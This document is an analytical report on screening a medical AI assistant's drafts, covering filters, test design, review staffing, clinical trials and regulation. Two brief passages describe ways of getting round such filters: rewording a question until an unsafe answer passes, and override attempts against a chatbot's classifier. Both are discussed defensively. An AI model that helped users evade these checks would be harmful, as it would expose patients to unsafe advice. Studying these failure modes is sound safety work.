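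Another guardrail, a hard check on terms, searches the source and the translation for drug names, using GSK's own dictionary, and for side effects, using MedDRA, a standard medical dictionary with about 28,000 preferred terms. Any term that appears in only one of the two texts stops the case and sends it for correction or review. The check can therefore catch a drug that the model left out as well as one that it added.

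In 20 randomly chosen cases, the check caught every drug name that the model had invented, but 20 cases are too few to show that it would never miss one. It also misses misspelled names, because they are not in the dictionary. If the translation spells a drug correctly once and wrongly later, the correct spelling satisfies the check. For side effects, the check would raise many false alarms. Many of these terms had no match even in the human translations, perhaps because side effects are often described in ordinary words.

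The same check would work poorly on the knee reply. If the patient's record does not mention ibuprofen, the check would stop the draft, but it would also stop any reply that recommends a new drug, however safe. If ibuprofen is already on the medication list, the draft would pass.

The remaining guardrail flags individual words by token-level uncertainty. A token is a word or part of a word, and before writing each one the model assigns a probability, *p*, to every token it could write next. The uncertainty is the entropy of these probabilities:

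*H* = −Σ *p* ln *p*

Entropy is near zero when one token is almost certain and high when many are about equally likely. The display highlights the most uncertain 10% of the text, with stronger colors for the top 5% and 1%.

Translations that the experts judged clinically accurate had higher average entropy than inaccurate ones, the opposite of what an error filter needs, and the difference was statistically significant. Hakim and colleagues suggest that the model may have been most confident where it was most likely to be wrong, though they still see the score as a potentially useful signal. The test compared averages for whole cases, so it does not show whether the highlighted words within a case are the wrong ones. A hospital that sent only the most uncertain drafts to a reviewer could still release its less accurate drafts unchecked.

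### Valid citations and overstated evidence

A reply can cite a real document and still claim more than the document supports. Suppose a reply tells a patient that a drug "causes liver damage" and cites a study in which the drug damaged the livers of rats. The study exists and concerns the right drug, so a check of the citation alone would pass the reply.

In June 2026, for their audit *Confident but unsupported* (2026), Shi, Ma and colleagues asked five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, to rate the risk of liver injury for 47 drugs. For each drug, each model answered three times from memory and three times from a packet of PubMed abstracts, giving 1,410 responses. A program had graded the evidence in the packet, for example as direct clinical evidence or as an animal result. With the packet, the models could cite only its contents and had to abstain if it held no direct evidence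 about the drug.

The packet held no direct evidence for 38 of the drugs. The models abstained on only 5.3% to 33.3% of these drugs when they answered from memory, but on all of them when they had the packet. The instructions required them to abstain in these cases, so the result shows that the models can follow such a rule. Shi and colleagues do not claim that the models recognized the lack of evidence by themselves.

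Every citation in the packet-based responses came from the packet, so a check for invented references would have found nothing wrong. Most of the remaining errors concerned the strength of the evidence. By the published percentages, about 7 of the 477 responses with citations misstated the evidence grade. That rate is low, but the prompt had given the models the grade. Ordinary retrieval returns ungraded passages, and a model that has to judge the strength of the evidence itself may well overstate it more often. A source check should therefore compare how certain a claim is, and whom it applies to, with the cited passage.

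An answer's tone can mislead even when its judgment is reasonable. In one case, a model answering from memory rated the blood-pressure drug aliskiren as low risk. An expert reviewer accepted the rating but objected to how reassuring the answer was, because the model had given a risk score of zero with high confidence.

A later search of PubMed titles and abstracts found direct evidence for five drugs that the packet had missed, so the packet had covered only 9 of 14 (64.3%). The models abstained on those five, as instructed, although evidence existed. "Not addressed" can therefore result from a failed search rather than a lack of evidence. If a draft reassures a patient, the filter should treat missing evidence as unknown risk.

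According to Microsoft's *Built-in Health Safeguards*, the company's healthcare agent service checks by default that the evidence behind an answer exists, is relevant and supports the answer. The service also checks for invented clinical codes. Microsoft also mentions detecting omissions, but gives no error rates for any of its checks. A hospital could test these checks by submitting answers that cite real documents and deliberately overstate them.

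### Repeated sampling when there is no source

Some answers have no document to check against. For these, semantic entropy estimates the model's uncertainty. The model answers the same question several times, with some randomness in the output, and the answers are grouped by meaning. The formula is the same as for token entropy, except that *p* is the share of answers in each group. If ten answers all recommend ibuprofen in different words, they form one group and the entropy is 0. If five recommend ibuprofen and five recommend paracetamol, it is 0.69. Token entropy, by contrast, can be high just because there are many ways to word the same advice.

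The method catches errors that vary from one answer to the next but misses those that the model repeats. Shi and colleagues did not compute semantic entropy, but they asked each question three times, and the results show how common repeated errors could be. When the models answered from memory about drugs without direct evidence in the packet, all three answers agreed for 89.5% to 94.7% of the drugs, depending on the model. Three of the models ran with little randomness, which makes repeated answers more alike.

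In the knee case, a model that never received the eGFR would probably recommend ibuprofen every time, so the entropy of its answers would be 0. A hospital can reasonably escalate a draft when the answers differ, but it should not approve a draft just because they agree.

### When the record is wrong

A source check can only be as accurate as its sources. VeriFact treats everything in the patient's record as true, but Chung and colleagues point out that records contain wrong diagnoses, misunderstandings and outdated text copied from earlier notes. Even after a clinician writes a new note correcting an error, the old note stays in the record, and the search can still retrieve it.

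If the knee draft states "Your kidneys are working normally", a clinic note from three years ago may support the statement even if it is no longer true. Dating each passage may not be enough to prevent this error. VeriFact performed about equally well when its passages came with dates and when they came with relevance scores, so Chung and colleagues suspected that the judge made little use of information about time. The kidney rule avoids the problem because it uses the latest result from the laboratory system.

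A wrong record can also make the check reject a correct draft. Suppose the chart lists a penicillin allergy, but the patient writes that a specialist has since ruled it out. A draft reply that accepts this would contradict the chart, and the filter would stop it. The filter cannot determine whether the chart or the patient is right, but if the system has stored what it retrieved, it can show the clinician the conflicting passage with its date and author. The clinician can then correct the chart as well as the reply.

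## Testing the filter and staffing the review behind it

After building its rule gates, classifiers and source checks, a hospital needs to find out how often they fail on its own patients and how many clinicians it needs to review the drafts they hold back. It can measure the error rates by testing the filters on drafts that clinicians have already judged. The review workload also depends on how often the assistant writes something harmful, which the hospital can learn only from live traffic.

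### Building the test set

A random sample of live drafts makes a poor test set because it contains few harmful ones. If 1% of drafts are harmful, a sample of 2,000 contains about 20. A filter that catches 18 of those could have a true sensitivity anywhere from 70% to 97%. If it catches 180 of 200, the range narrows to 85% to 93%. The hospital should therefore add harmful drafts to the test set, preferably real mistakes by its own assistant, and cover every row of the hazard log.

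Two clinicians should judge each draft separately, with the patient's chart open and the filter's verdict hidden. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues used a similar procedure in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a randomized trial at Penda Health, which runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Two physicians reviewed each reported treatment failure and discussed any disagreement, and a third decided the cases they could not settle.

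Even trained reviewers often disagree. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), 108 physicians looked for errors in records from the same clinics. They had reference examples, training by video call and regular help sessions, but when two of them rated the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained an error was low, with a kappa of 0.22 to 0.29.

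Mistaken labels matter most when harm is rare. Suppose reviewers correctly label all 100 harmful drafts among 10,000 but mislabel 2% of the acceptable ones as harmful. That adds 198 false labels, and a perfect filter would appear to catch only 100 of 298 harmful drafts, or 34%. It is therefore worth the time to have a second reviewer check every "harmful" label.

Model judges could label more drafts for less money, but they may favor the tool under test. In Korom and colleagues' study, two OpenAI models agreed with the physicians slightly more often than the physicians agreed with each other. The models' ratings also showed a larger benefit from Penda's tool, which runs on an OpenAI model. By GPT-4.1's ratings, the tool reduced treatment errors by 21.5%, compared with 12.7% by the physicians' ratings. One possible reason is that clinicians had revised their notes to address one language model's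 feedback before another graded them.

### Fixing the threshold before the test

The team should choose the filter's threshold on one set of drafts and test it on another. A threshold chosen to suit the test drafts will perform better on them than in use. Before the test, the team should record the threshold, the software versions and the pass marks, such as flagging at least 180 of 200 harmful drafts and at most 5% of acceptable ones. If the filter fails and the developers study its mistakes, the team should use new drafts for the next test.

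Some model judges have no numeric threshold. Penda's tool, AI Consult, grades a clinician's notes as green, yellow or red, and its prompt defines each color with examples. Penda's staff wrote examples that made missing vital signs a red alert. They relaxed the standard for incomplete patient histories, because meeting it would have required clinicians to document far more than they usually did. For a judge like this, the team has to freeze the prompt before the test.

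### What zero failures in 200 tests allows

If a filter fails on a share *p* of cases, the chance that it gets through *n* independent tests without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^200 = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 1.5%

A filter with a true failure rate of 1.5% would therefore pass all 200 tests about one time in twenty. The upper limit of 1.9% given earlier for the same result comes from a two-sided interval, which is slightly more cautious. The 1.5% figure is approximately 3 divided by the number of tests, so showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 tests without a failure.

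The calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the reviewers recognize failures. Two reviews of an early version of AI Consult at Penda show how much the reviewers matter. Penda's own quality team audited 100 random cases, could assess 99, and found no unsafe advice, so the plausible upper limit for the rate was about 3%. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later review, in which a panel of physicians found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 records (7.8%) from July to September 2024. At that rate, the chance of 99 clean cases in a row is about 1 in 3,000. The two groups of reviewers probably had different standards for harm, though the cases or the tool may also have changed.

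### Altered inputs

The team should also test pairs of cases that differ in one detail. The ibuprofen draft for the patient with an eGFR of 28 should go to a clinician. It should still go to one if the draft uses the name "Nurofen", misspells the drug's name or puts the advice at the end of a long reply, or if the kidney result is missing. If the patient instead has a recent eGFR of 74, the kidney rule should not flag the draft.

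A filter gets credit for a pair only if it judges both wordings correctly. Otherwise, a filter that flags every mention of ibuprofen would score well on the altered wordings. The team should rerun the pairs after every change to the software, even one as small as the rewording that made the mental-health filter block more replies.

### From error rates to a daily workload

Suppose a health service's assistant produces 10,000 outputs a day and 1% of them, or 100, are harmful. A filter with 90% sensitivity catches 90 and misses 10. With 95% specificity, it also flags 5% of the 9,900 acceptable outputs, which is 495 false alarms. Only 90 of the 585 flags, or about 15%, are correct. If a clinician spends two minutes on each flag, the review takes 19.5 hours a day, or nearly two and a half eight-hour shifts with no breaks.

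The next table changes one figure at a time:

| Set-up | Harmful outputs missed | False alarms | Flags that are right | Review time per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 10 | 495 | 15% | 19.5 hours |
| Sensitivity of 99% | 1 | 495 | 17% | 19.8 hours |
| Specificity of 99% | 10 | 99 | 48% | 6.3 hours |
| Only 0.1% of outputs harmful | 1 | about 500 | 2% | 17 hours |

Nearly all the work comes from false alarms, so specificity determines how many staff the hospital needs. As the last row shows, if the assistant makes a tenth as many harmful errors, the review takes almost as long, but clinicians find a real problem in only about one flag in 56.

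Some general-purpose guards blocked more than 5% of harmless medical questions, so a specificity of 95% is not unusually low. The workload also depends on the assistant, since the Duke filter withheld almost none of one model's drafts and about half of another's.

### Why layers do not simply multiply

A second filter could catch some of the 10 harmful outputs that get through each day, but it helps less if it tends to miss the same outputs as the first. If each filter misses 10% and their mistakes are independent, together they miss 10% of 10%, or 1%, which is one harmful output a day. But if the second filter misses half of what the first one missed, together they miss 5%, or five a day.

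Filters often make the same mistakes because they depend on the same information. If the search leaves the eGFR out of the retrieved text, a classifier and a model judge reading that text will both miss the danger in the ibuprofen draft. A rule that gets the eGFR from the laboratory system can still catch it, so adding a new source of information may help more than adding another model. The hospital can measure the overlap in misses by running two filters on the same harmful drafts. Each filter should miss about 20 of 200 drafts. If they share only 2 misses, they are close to independent, but 10 shared misses would mean a lot of overlap.

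A second filter also adds false alarms. If either filter can hold an output, each has 95% specificity and their false alarms are independent, false alarms rise from 495 to about 965 a day, and daily review takes about 35 hours. Requiring both filters to agree before holding an output would cut false alarms to about 25 a day, but the pair would catch only 81 of the 100 harmful outputs if their misses were also independent.

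### The silent run and the release

In a silent run, also called shadow mode, the filter checks live drafts and logs its verdicts but does not hold any drafts or show anyone the results. The hospital learns how many flags to expect, how fast the filter runs at busy times and, after clinicians review a sample of the flags, how many are right. It learns less about misses because harmful outputs are rare among those the filter doesn't flag. In the example, the rate is about one in 940, so a sample of 200 unflagged outputs would probably contain none. The hospital still has to estimate sensitivity mainly from the labelled test set.

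In early 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to about half of its clinicians and ran it in shadow mode, with its alerts hidden, for the rest. About 40% of visits in the shadow-mode group ended with at least one problem that the tool rated red. At first, the rate was only slightly lower among clinicians who could see the alerts. Korom and colleagues report that, in response, Penda began coaching clinicians who were not acting on red alerts.

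A silent run can also record a danger that nobody acts on. One patient in the shadow-mode group, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heart rate, died after a visit in which the tool raised several red alerts. Reviewers concluded that the alerts might have prevented the lapse in care if the clinician had seen and followed them. Before starting a silent run, the hospital should decide who checks the most serious flags and how quickly, even though acting on them makes the results harder to interpret.

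A staged release can reveal problems that earlier tests missed. During the first month, Penda's staff watched clinicians work and found that the tool had slowed because so many requests were running at once. Engineers rewrote the code and cut the average response time to under three seconds. After feedback from clinicians, Penda also removed requests for tests that its clinics could not perform. Sampling has to continue after the release, since the assistant and its users will change.

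### What clinicians do with alerts

The staffing estimate assumes that the reviewing clinician handles every flag correctly, but experience with older medication alerts suggests otherwise. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, a review, cites override rates of 49% to 96% for drug interaction alerts, with a median of 87%. It also describes a medical center whose clinicians received an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of which later proved clinically insignificant. The center withdrew the system and redesigned it with 75% fewer alerts.

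Clinicians who see mostly false alarms may start dismissing alerts by habit, which is called alert fatigue. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that they may then overlook the few alerts that could prevent harm. In the staffing example, if reviewers dismissed a fifth of the 90 correct flags, 18 more harmful outputs would reach patients each day, bringing the total to 28.

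An alert can be medically correct and still waste a clinician's time. *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* found that most alerts in one hospital system had appropriate content, but many were not relevant to the patient. Design faults cause other unneeded alerts. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert meant for staff admitting a patient to the hospital that also appeared when an outpatient clinician opened the record.

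Alerts that use more patient information can do better. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* followed alerts about ibuprofen and related drugs for patients whose genes make them break down some of these drugs slowly. Clinicians overrode 37% of 2,361 alerts. By the published counts, they overrode 60% when the patient had taken such a drug before and 4% otherwise. Some of those overrides may have been reasonable, since a patient's past tolerance of a drug is useful evidence. But a drug that a patient has taken safely for years can become dangerous if kidney function falls.

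How much an alert interrupts the user also matters. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* describes a specialty hospital that sorts its alerts into three levels. The system intercepted 96.9% of problem prescriptions at the mandatory level, 54.2% at the warning level and 1.0% at the reminder level. The levels covered different kinds of problems, so the degree of interruption may not explain the whole difference. Still, a hospital should not count a reminder as protection against a dangerous drug.

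### Automation bias

Clinicians can also accept computer advice too readily, a tendency called automation bias. It matters most for drafts the filter allows, because the clinician may assume software has already checked them.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial in Pakistan from June to August 2025. The 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the advice on three cases contained deliberate errors. Their diagnostic scores averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for those given error-free advice, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. About 70% of the participants consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When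 AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. If the scores cover all six cases and the errors lowered scores only on the three cases where they appeared, the loss on those three was about 28 points.

Experience makes reviewers less likely to be misled by wrong AI suggestions, but does not prevent it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they thought was an AI system. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The researchers had made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust.

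In both experiments, errors were far more common than they should be in drafts that have passed a working filter. In the staffing example, a clinician who reads 50 allowed drafts a day would see a harmful one about once every 19 working days. Long runs of good drafts could make clinicians less attentive than the participants were, although neither study tested this.

A warning matched to the case may help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians received advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. One group also saw the model's overall accuracy on a benchmark, along with a rating and a traffic-light color for each piece of advice. The rating and color were based on the average judgment of three models from different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a 95% interval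 from 1.4 to 13.9. The trial tested these cues together, so it does not show which of them helped. A green light on bad advice could also make the bias worse.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found no sign of automation bias in a live-care trial of a chatbot that gathered information from patients before they saw a specialist. The researchers could not reliably distinguish notes by physicians who had received the chatbot's output from notes by physicians who had not. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but the result would be the same if physicians had ignored the output, and the comparison does not show how they would respond to a wrong suggestion.

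### AI Consult and its results to date

The same human problems arise with AI Consult, although the roles are reversed and the software checks the clinician's work. Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship. The 2024 version required them to click a button to get feedback, and they used it in only about 60% of visits. Among the 115 records from that year with harmful recommendations, 67 of the recommendations ended up in the final notes. But the tool's feedback also led clinicians to remove a risk from their own notes in 118 records.

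The 2025 version runs automatically whenever a clinician finishes a section of the record. A green check mark means the tool found no concern. A yellow bell marks advice the clinician can choose to open, and a red alert opens a window the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. Penda added the green mark after noticing that clinicians were waiting in case an alert appeared. It had also tried running the check only when the patient moved on to the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to change.

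Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits with and without this version. Clinicians who had it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, according to physicians who did not know which group a visit came from. Their visits took longer, a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0. After Penda introduced coaching and showed clinicians how they compared with their peers, the share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20%. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

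Physicians found treatment errors in 33.6% of the visits where the tool's final rating for treatment was green, compared with 68.1% where it was red. The ratings therefore helped indicate risk, but a hospital that reviewed only red cases would have missed many errors. The exact percentages are uncertain because the physicians often disagreed.

Agweyu and colleagues' randomized trial then measured patient outcomes, enrolling 9,691 people between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had AI Consult and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds ratio was instead 0.77 in the tool's favor, but the 95% interval of 0.55 to 1.08 was also consistent with no effect. The clinicians' notes, diagnoses and treatment plans were better with the tool.

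The trial also examined 1,000 red alerts. Independent physicians rated 91.8% of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4.2% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The reviewers considered the clinicians' choice justified in only 28.4%. Unlike the earlier study, the trial added no incentives to use the tool, which may have limited its effect.

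Individual patients can still benefit a great deal. Michigan Public (2026) reported on a clinical officer at Penda who credited the tool with helping her notice signs of a heart defect in an infant she would otherwise have sent home, and a specialist confirmed the diagnosis. Such cases are too rare to shift an average over two weeks. Detecting a modest effect on rare events such as deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients, according to the trial report.

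### The Woebot trial

A mental-health chatbot has no clinician reading each reply, so its safety depends more on its filter. In *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention*, Campellone, Flom and colleagues (2025) tested a version of the chatbot Woebot that used language models to write some of its replies. In October 2023, they randomly assigned 81 adults to this version and 79 to one with scripted replies for a two-week trial.

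A classifier checked every message for signs that the user intended to harm themselves or someone else. If it found any, the app withheld the message from the language model and offered a list of helplines. Another classifier checked for gibberish, unrelated questions and attempts to override the instructions, and steered the user back to the exercise. The prompt told the model not to diagnose, give medical advice or use offensive language. Before a reply reached the user, software checked its format and searched it for banned words. Microsoft's content filter screened both the prompt and the reply for categories such as hate and self-harm.

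Before the trial, testers played 42 invented users and found no violations. Afterwards, two members of the study team reviewed each of the 2,207 generated replies and found none that broke the rules. No adverse events were serious or related to the app. Four replies followed the rules but were undesirable. Three were in Spanish, after a user wrote in Spanish, and the fourth, sent to a user with a hangover, included the claim that drinking too much "can mean having a good time and creating memories."

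With no failures in 2,207 replies, the plausible upper limit on the failure rate is about 1 in 740, if the replies are independent. But the replies involved only 81 users, and harm should be measured per user. With no serious events among those users, the true rate over two weeks could still be as high as 3.6%. If the app seriously harmed one user in 1,000, there would be a 92% chance of no cases in a trial of this size.

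The trial also excluded people who had attempted suicide in the past year or had suicidal thoughts with a plan or intent, the users for whom a bad reply would be most dangerous. Campellone and colleagues, who worked for the company that makes Woebot, call the trial exploratory. They report how often the classifier detected concerning messages but not how many it missed. The OpenAI models they used are also several generations old.

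### What a withheld answer should say

When the filter holds an answer for review, the patient may act before a clinician replies. The Duke filter's fixed advice to consult a healthcare provider doesn't help someone who has just tried to do that. Woebot's model was told to say "Sorry, let's try again" and repeat its request if it could not answer. That suits a misunderstood step in a mood exercise, but in a medical chat it would encourage the patient to reword the question until an unsafe answer got through.

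A better message says that a person will reply and when, what to avoid in the meantime, and which symptoms cannot wait. For the knee patient, a hospital's clinicians might approve this text:

> We have received your question about knee pain. A nurse will reply by 5 p.m. tomorrow. Until then, please do not start a new painkiller, including one from a shop, without asking a pharmacist or doctor who knows your medical history. If your knee is hot and swollen and you have a fever, get urgent medical care today.

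The text includes the warning that matters most for this patient. It leaves out the eGFR, because the patient may not know about the kidney disease and should hear about it from a clinician. It also leaves out which rule stopped the draft, since that could alarm the patient or help someone trying to get around the filter. The hospital can attach a different approved message to each type of hazard, such as one that opens with the emergency and poison-control numbers when a question suggests an overdose.

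The promised reply time has to match the staffing. Two clinicians who each review flags for eight hours a day, at two minutes per flag, can clear 480 a day. If the filter raises 585 a day, the backlog grows by 105 daily and after five days exceeds a full day's work. By then, many patients who were promised a next-day answer will still be waiting, and some will have bought ibuprofen without one.

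## What the law requires of filters and records

A hospital also needs to know which laws apply to its filter and its review process. England's standards DCB0129 and DCB0160 deal mainly with the hazards of health software. Other rules determine which logs a hospital must keep, whether the software needs a regulator's approval, and who pays if a patient is harmed. European Union law already includes a duty to keep logs of high-risk AI, but the duty will not apply to medical devices until August 2028. In the United States, the main federal question is whether the software is a medical device, and one function of a product can count as a device while another does not.

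### The EU's AI Act after the 2026 Omnibus

The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. For systems it classes as high-risk, it sets extra duties, which differ between the provider that develops the system and the deployer that uses it. A hospital that buys a portal assistant is a deployer, and one that builds its own may also count as a provider.

The EU amended the Act with the Digital Omnibus on AI (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744), which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The amendment postponed the high-risk duties. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and law enforcement, and 2 August 2028 for systems that come under EU product-safety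 law, including those in medical devices. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, respectively.

According to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a practical reason for the delay is that the EU is still developing the technical standards, the system for assessing whether products comply, and the European Commission's guidelines. The Commission still had to issue guidelines on risk and quality management when FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) appeared. A hospital can plan for 2028, but it may have to choose a filter before those documents are ready.

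Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the Omnibus also extends the legal basis in EU data-protection law for certain processing of personal data to detect bias. That could help a hospital test whether its filter misses dangerous drafts more often for some patient groups than for others.

When the high-risk duties start for the portal assistant depends on what kind of product it is. If it is a high-risk system in a medical device, they start in August 2028. White & Case list access to essential public services, but not health care, among the areas with the earlier date, so software that decides which patients get care first needs closer legal review. The high-risk duties would not apply to an assistant that falls into neither group.

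### Six months of logs

Article 26 of the Act sets the deployer's duties for high-risk systems. *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026), a summary by the consultancy Cognizant, lists the main ones. The hospital must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must keep the system's automatically generated logs for at least six months. If it identifies a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider and the relevant authorities.

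The requirement that reviewers have authority would seem to exclude a reviewer for the portal assistant who can read drafts but not stop them. Training is easy to document, but the Pakistani trial of automation bias showed that it is harder to rely on.

The six-month period is only a minimum, and it does not determine what a log contains. If a vendor's system records only the time and the filter's score, the hospital can keep that log for six months and still be unable to tell whether the assistant received the patient's eGFR. The hospital should therefore agree on the log's contents before it signs the contract. It may also want to keep logs for longer, but it would then hold more patient data, which it has to justify under data-protection law.

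### Which software the FDA treats as a device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and software can be one. Makers of a device may need the agency's clearance or approval before they sell it. Through the 21st Century Cures Act, Congress excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a device. The software must meet all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory device, or a pattern or signal from a system that takes measurements from the body.
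2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as facts about a patient or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional.
4. It enables the professional to independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on it.

The criteria are binding law. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the agency's non-binding interpretation of them. FDA issued it on 29 January to replace a version from earlier that month.

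A filter can look up the latest eGFR in a patient's chart and still meet the first two criteria, because the FDA treats a single laboratory result in a health record as medical information. The FDA treats the repeated readings of a continuous glucose monitor as a pattern instead. Software that turns an instrument's raw signal into a test result cannot qualify.

The third criterion is harder for the assistant to meet. Software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device, so an assistant that sends its own replies would be a device. The knee reply is a mixed case, because the assistant addresses the text to the patient but a clinician reads it first. Several of the FDA's favorable examples involve output that a professional should review, revise and finalize. The hospital could argue that its drafts are similar, but the argument is weak if clinicians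 send nearly all of them unread.

The wording of the draft also matters. The FDA accepts a prioritized list of treatments based on the type of arthritis in a patient's record, and a list of over-the-counter allergy medicines for a clinician to consider. It does not accept a specific treatment directive, and "take 400 mg up to three times a day" looks like one. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other requirements, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules. That exception probably does not apply to a sore knee, which has several reasonable treatments. The hospital would have a stronger case if the assistant showed the clinician a few options, such as paracetamol, a skin gel and exercises, with the relevant facts from the chart beside each.

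The kidney rule is more likely to qualify for the exclusion than the assistant is. The FDA's examples of software that can qualify include a warning that a patient with asthma should not receive a certain type of beta-blocker, and an alert about low potassium when someone prescribes digoxin. The kidney rule also compares a drug with a fact about the patient, although the FDA's examples concern prescriptions rather than drafts by a language model. A rule that escalates the draft also leaves the decision with the clinician. A block that the clinician could not override would be harder to defend, because the FDA says that software that replaces or directs professional judgment does not meet the third criterion.

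### Reviewing the basis of a recommendation

The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by stating the intended use, the intended user and the patients for whom the software is suitable. Developers should also identify the required input data and explain in plain language how they built and validated the software. The screen should show the clinician the relevant facts about the patient and indicate any data that are missing or corrupted. Developers may use another approach if it gives the clinician the same ability to check the software's recommendations.

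The kidney rule could meet most of this with a short alert:

> This draft was held because it recommends ibuprofen and the patient's latest eGFR, from three weeks ago, is 28, below the hospital's threshold of 30. No kidney specialist has given approval in the last 90 days. Selecting this message shows the laboratory result and the source of the threshold.

A clinician can check each part of that alert within a minute, but cannot check a classifier's score of 0.93 in the same way. The FDA expects adequate background information even if the software is complex or proprietary, so a vendor cannot meet the recommendation by calling its model a trade secret. A written explanation from a model judge is also insufficient if it does not reflect the facts or logic behind the verdict.

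The FDA wants recommendations to be based on inputs that include all material information. If the search misses the eGFR, the assistant's draft falls short of that standard for the patient who most needs it, and the clinician cannot see the omission on screen. An output filter that reads the laboratory system directly can add the missing value. The FDA also advises developers to put the most relevant facts first and avoid overloading the user, which matters to clinicians who already dismiss most medication alerts.

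The agency's reasoning draws on automation bias. The agency distinguishes errors of commission, in which a user follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which a user fails to act because the software gave no prompt. The ibuprofen draft could cause either error. A clinician may accept the drug because the assistant suggested it, or skip checking the kidney results because the filter raised no flag.

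Because the bias grows when people lack time to think, the FDA does not consider software for urgent decisions to meet the fourth criterion. For example, software that predicts a patient's future cardiovascular risk can fall outside the agency's oversight, but not if it predicts an event within the next 24 hours. The FDA makes a similar distinction between software for choosing a care pathway for chronic low back pain and software for choosing one for acute pain after an injury.

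The hospital's filter could therefore contain both device and non-device rules. A message about a sore knee can usually wait until the next day, so the kidney rule is probably not time-critical. A rule that detects signs of a stroke in a patient's message almost certainly is, which could make it a device. The FDA has a separate policy for products that combine device and non-device functions. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency still has not defined "time-critical". The law firm also criticizes the guidance for not addressing AI or tools for consumers. The FDA does state that software advising patients is a device, but it refers to older policies for how it will treat such software.

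The fourth criterion concerns what the software is designed to allow and does not require proof that clinicians catch errors in practice, although the FDA notes that some developers may need to run usability tests. The Epic Sepsis Model, which alerts hospital staff to possible sepsis, shows why this can be dangerous. According to Cognizant, the model ran as decision support without FDA clearance, under the hospitals' own governance, and an outside validation found that it missed 67% of patients who had sepsis. If a filter does not count as a device, the hospital has to measure the filter's failure rate itself.

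In August 2025, the FDA finalized guidance on plans that describe future changes to AI software and how the developer will test and monitor them, according to *AI liability* in Becker's Hospital Review. Such a plan would suit a filter that counts as a device if its rules or prompts change often. The plan should cover prompts as well as model versions, because rewording a prompt can change the verdicts, as it did in the mental-health study.

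The FDA's four criteria determine what counts as a device, but they don't set how long logs must be kept. A US hospital has to separately check its duties under health-privacy law, including the federal statute HIPAA.

### State laws on clinicians and chatbots

State legislatures have been more active than Congress. Legislatures in 30 states passed 115 AI measures in 2026, according to the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group whose count KFF cites in *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* (2026). Governors had signed 108 of them by mid-October.

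A California law requires health facilities to ensure that clinicians retain independent judgment when they use clinical AI tools. A "send" button gives clinicians the formal power to decide, but working conditions can prevent them from using it. If a hospital expected a nurse to clear a draft every 20 seconds, it would have trouble showing that the nurse used independent judgment about kidney function.

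At least five states passed laws in 2026 that restrict AI in mental health care, generally by requiring a licensed human professional to provide therapy. Most are already in effect, and those in Rhode Island and California take effect in January 2027. An output filter that adds a crisis number or a referral may make a chatbot's reply safer, but it does not meet the requirement for a licensed professional. Eight states also limited health insurers' ability to deny or reduce coverage based solely on AI.

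A federal law could override some of these rules. The Trump administration has urged Congress to pre-empt state AI laws it considers unduly burdensome. KFF considers broad pre-emption less likely now that Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, because many of them have opposed it without federal rules in place.

### Who is liable for a harmful reply

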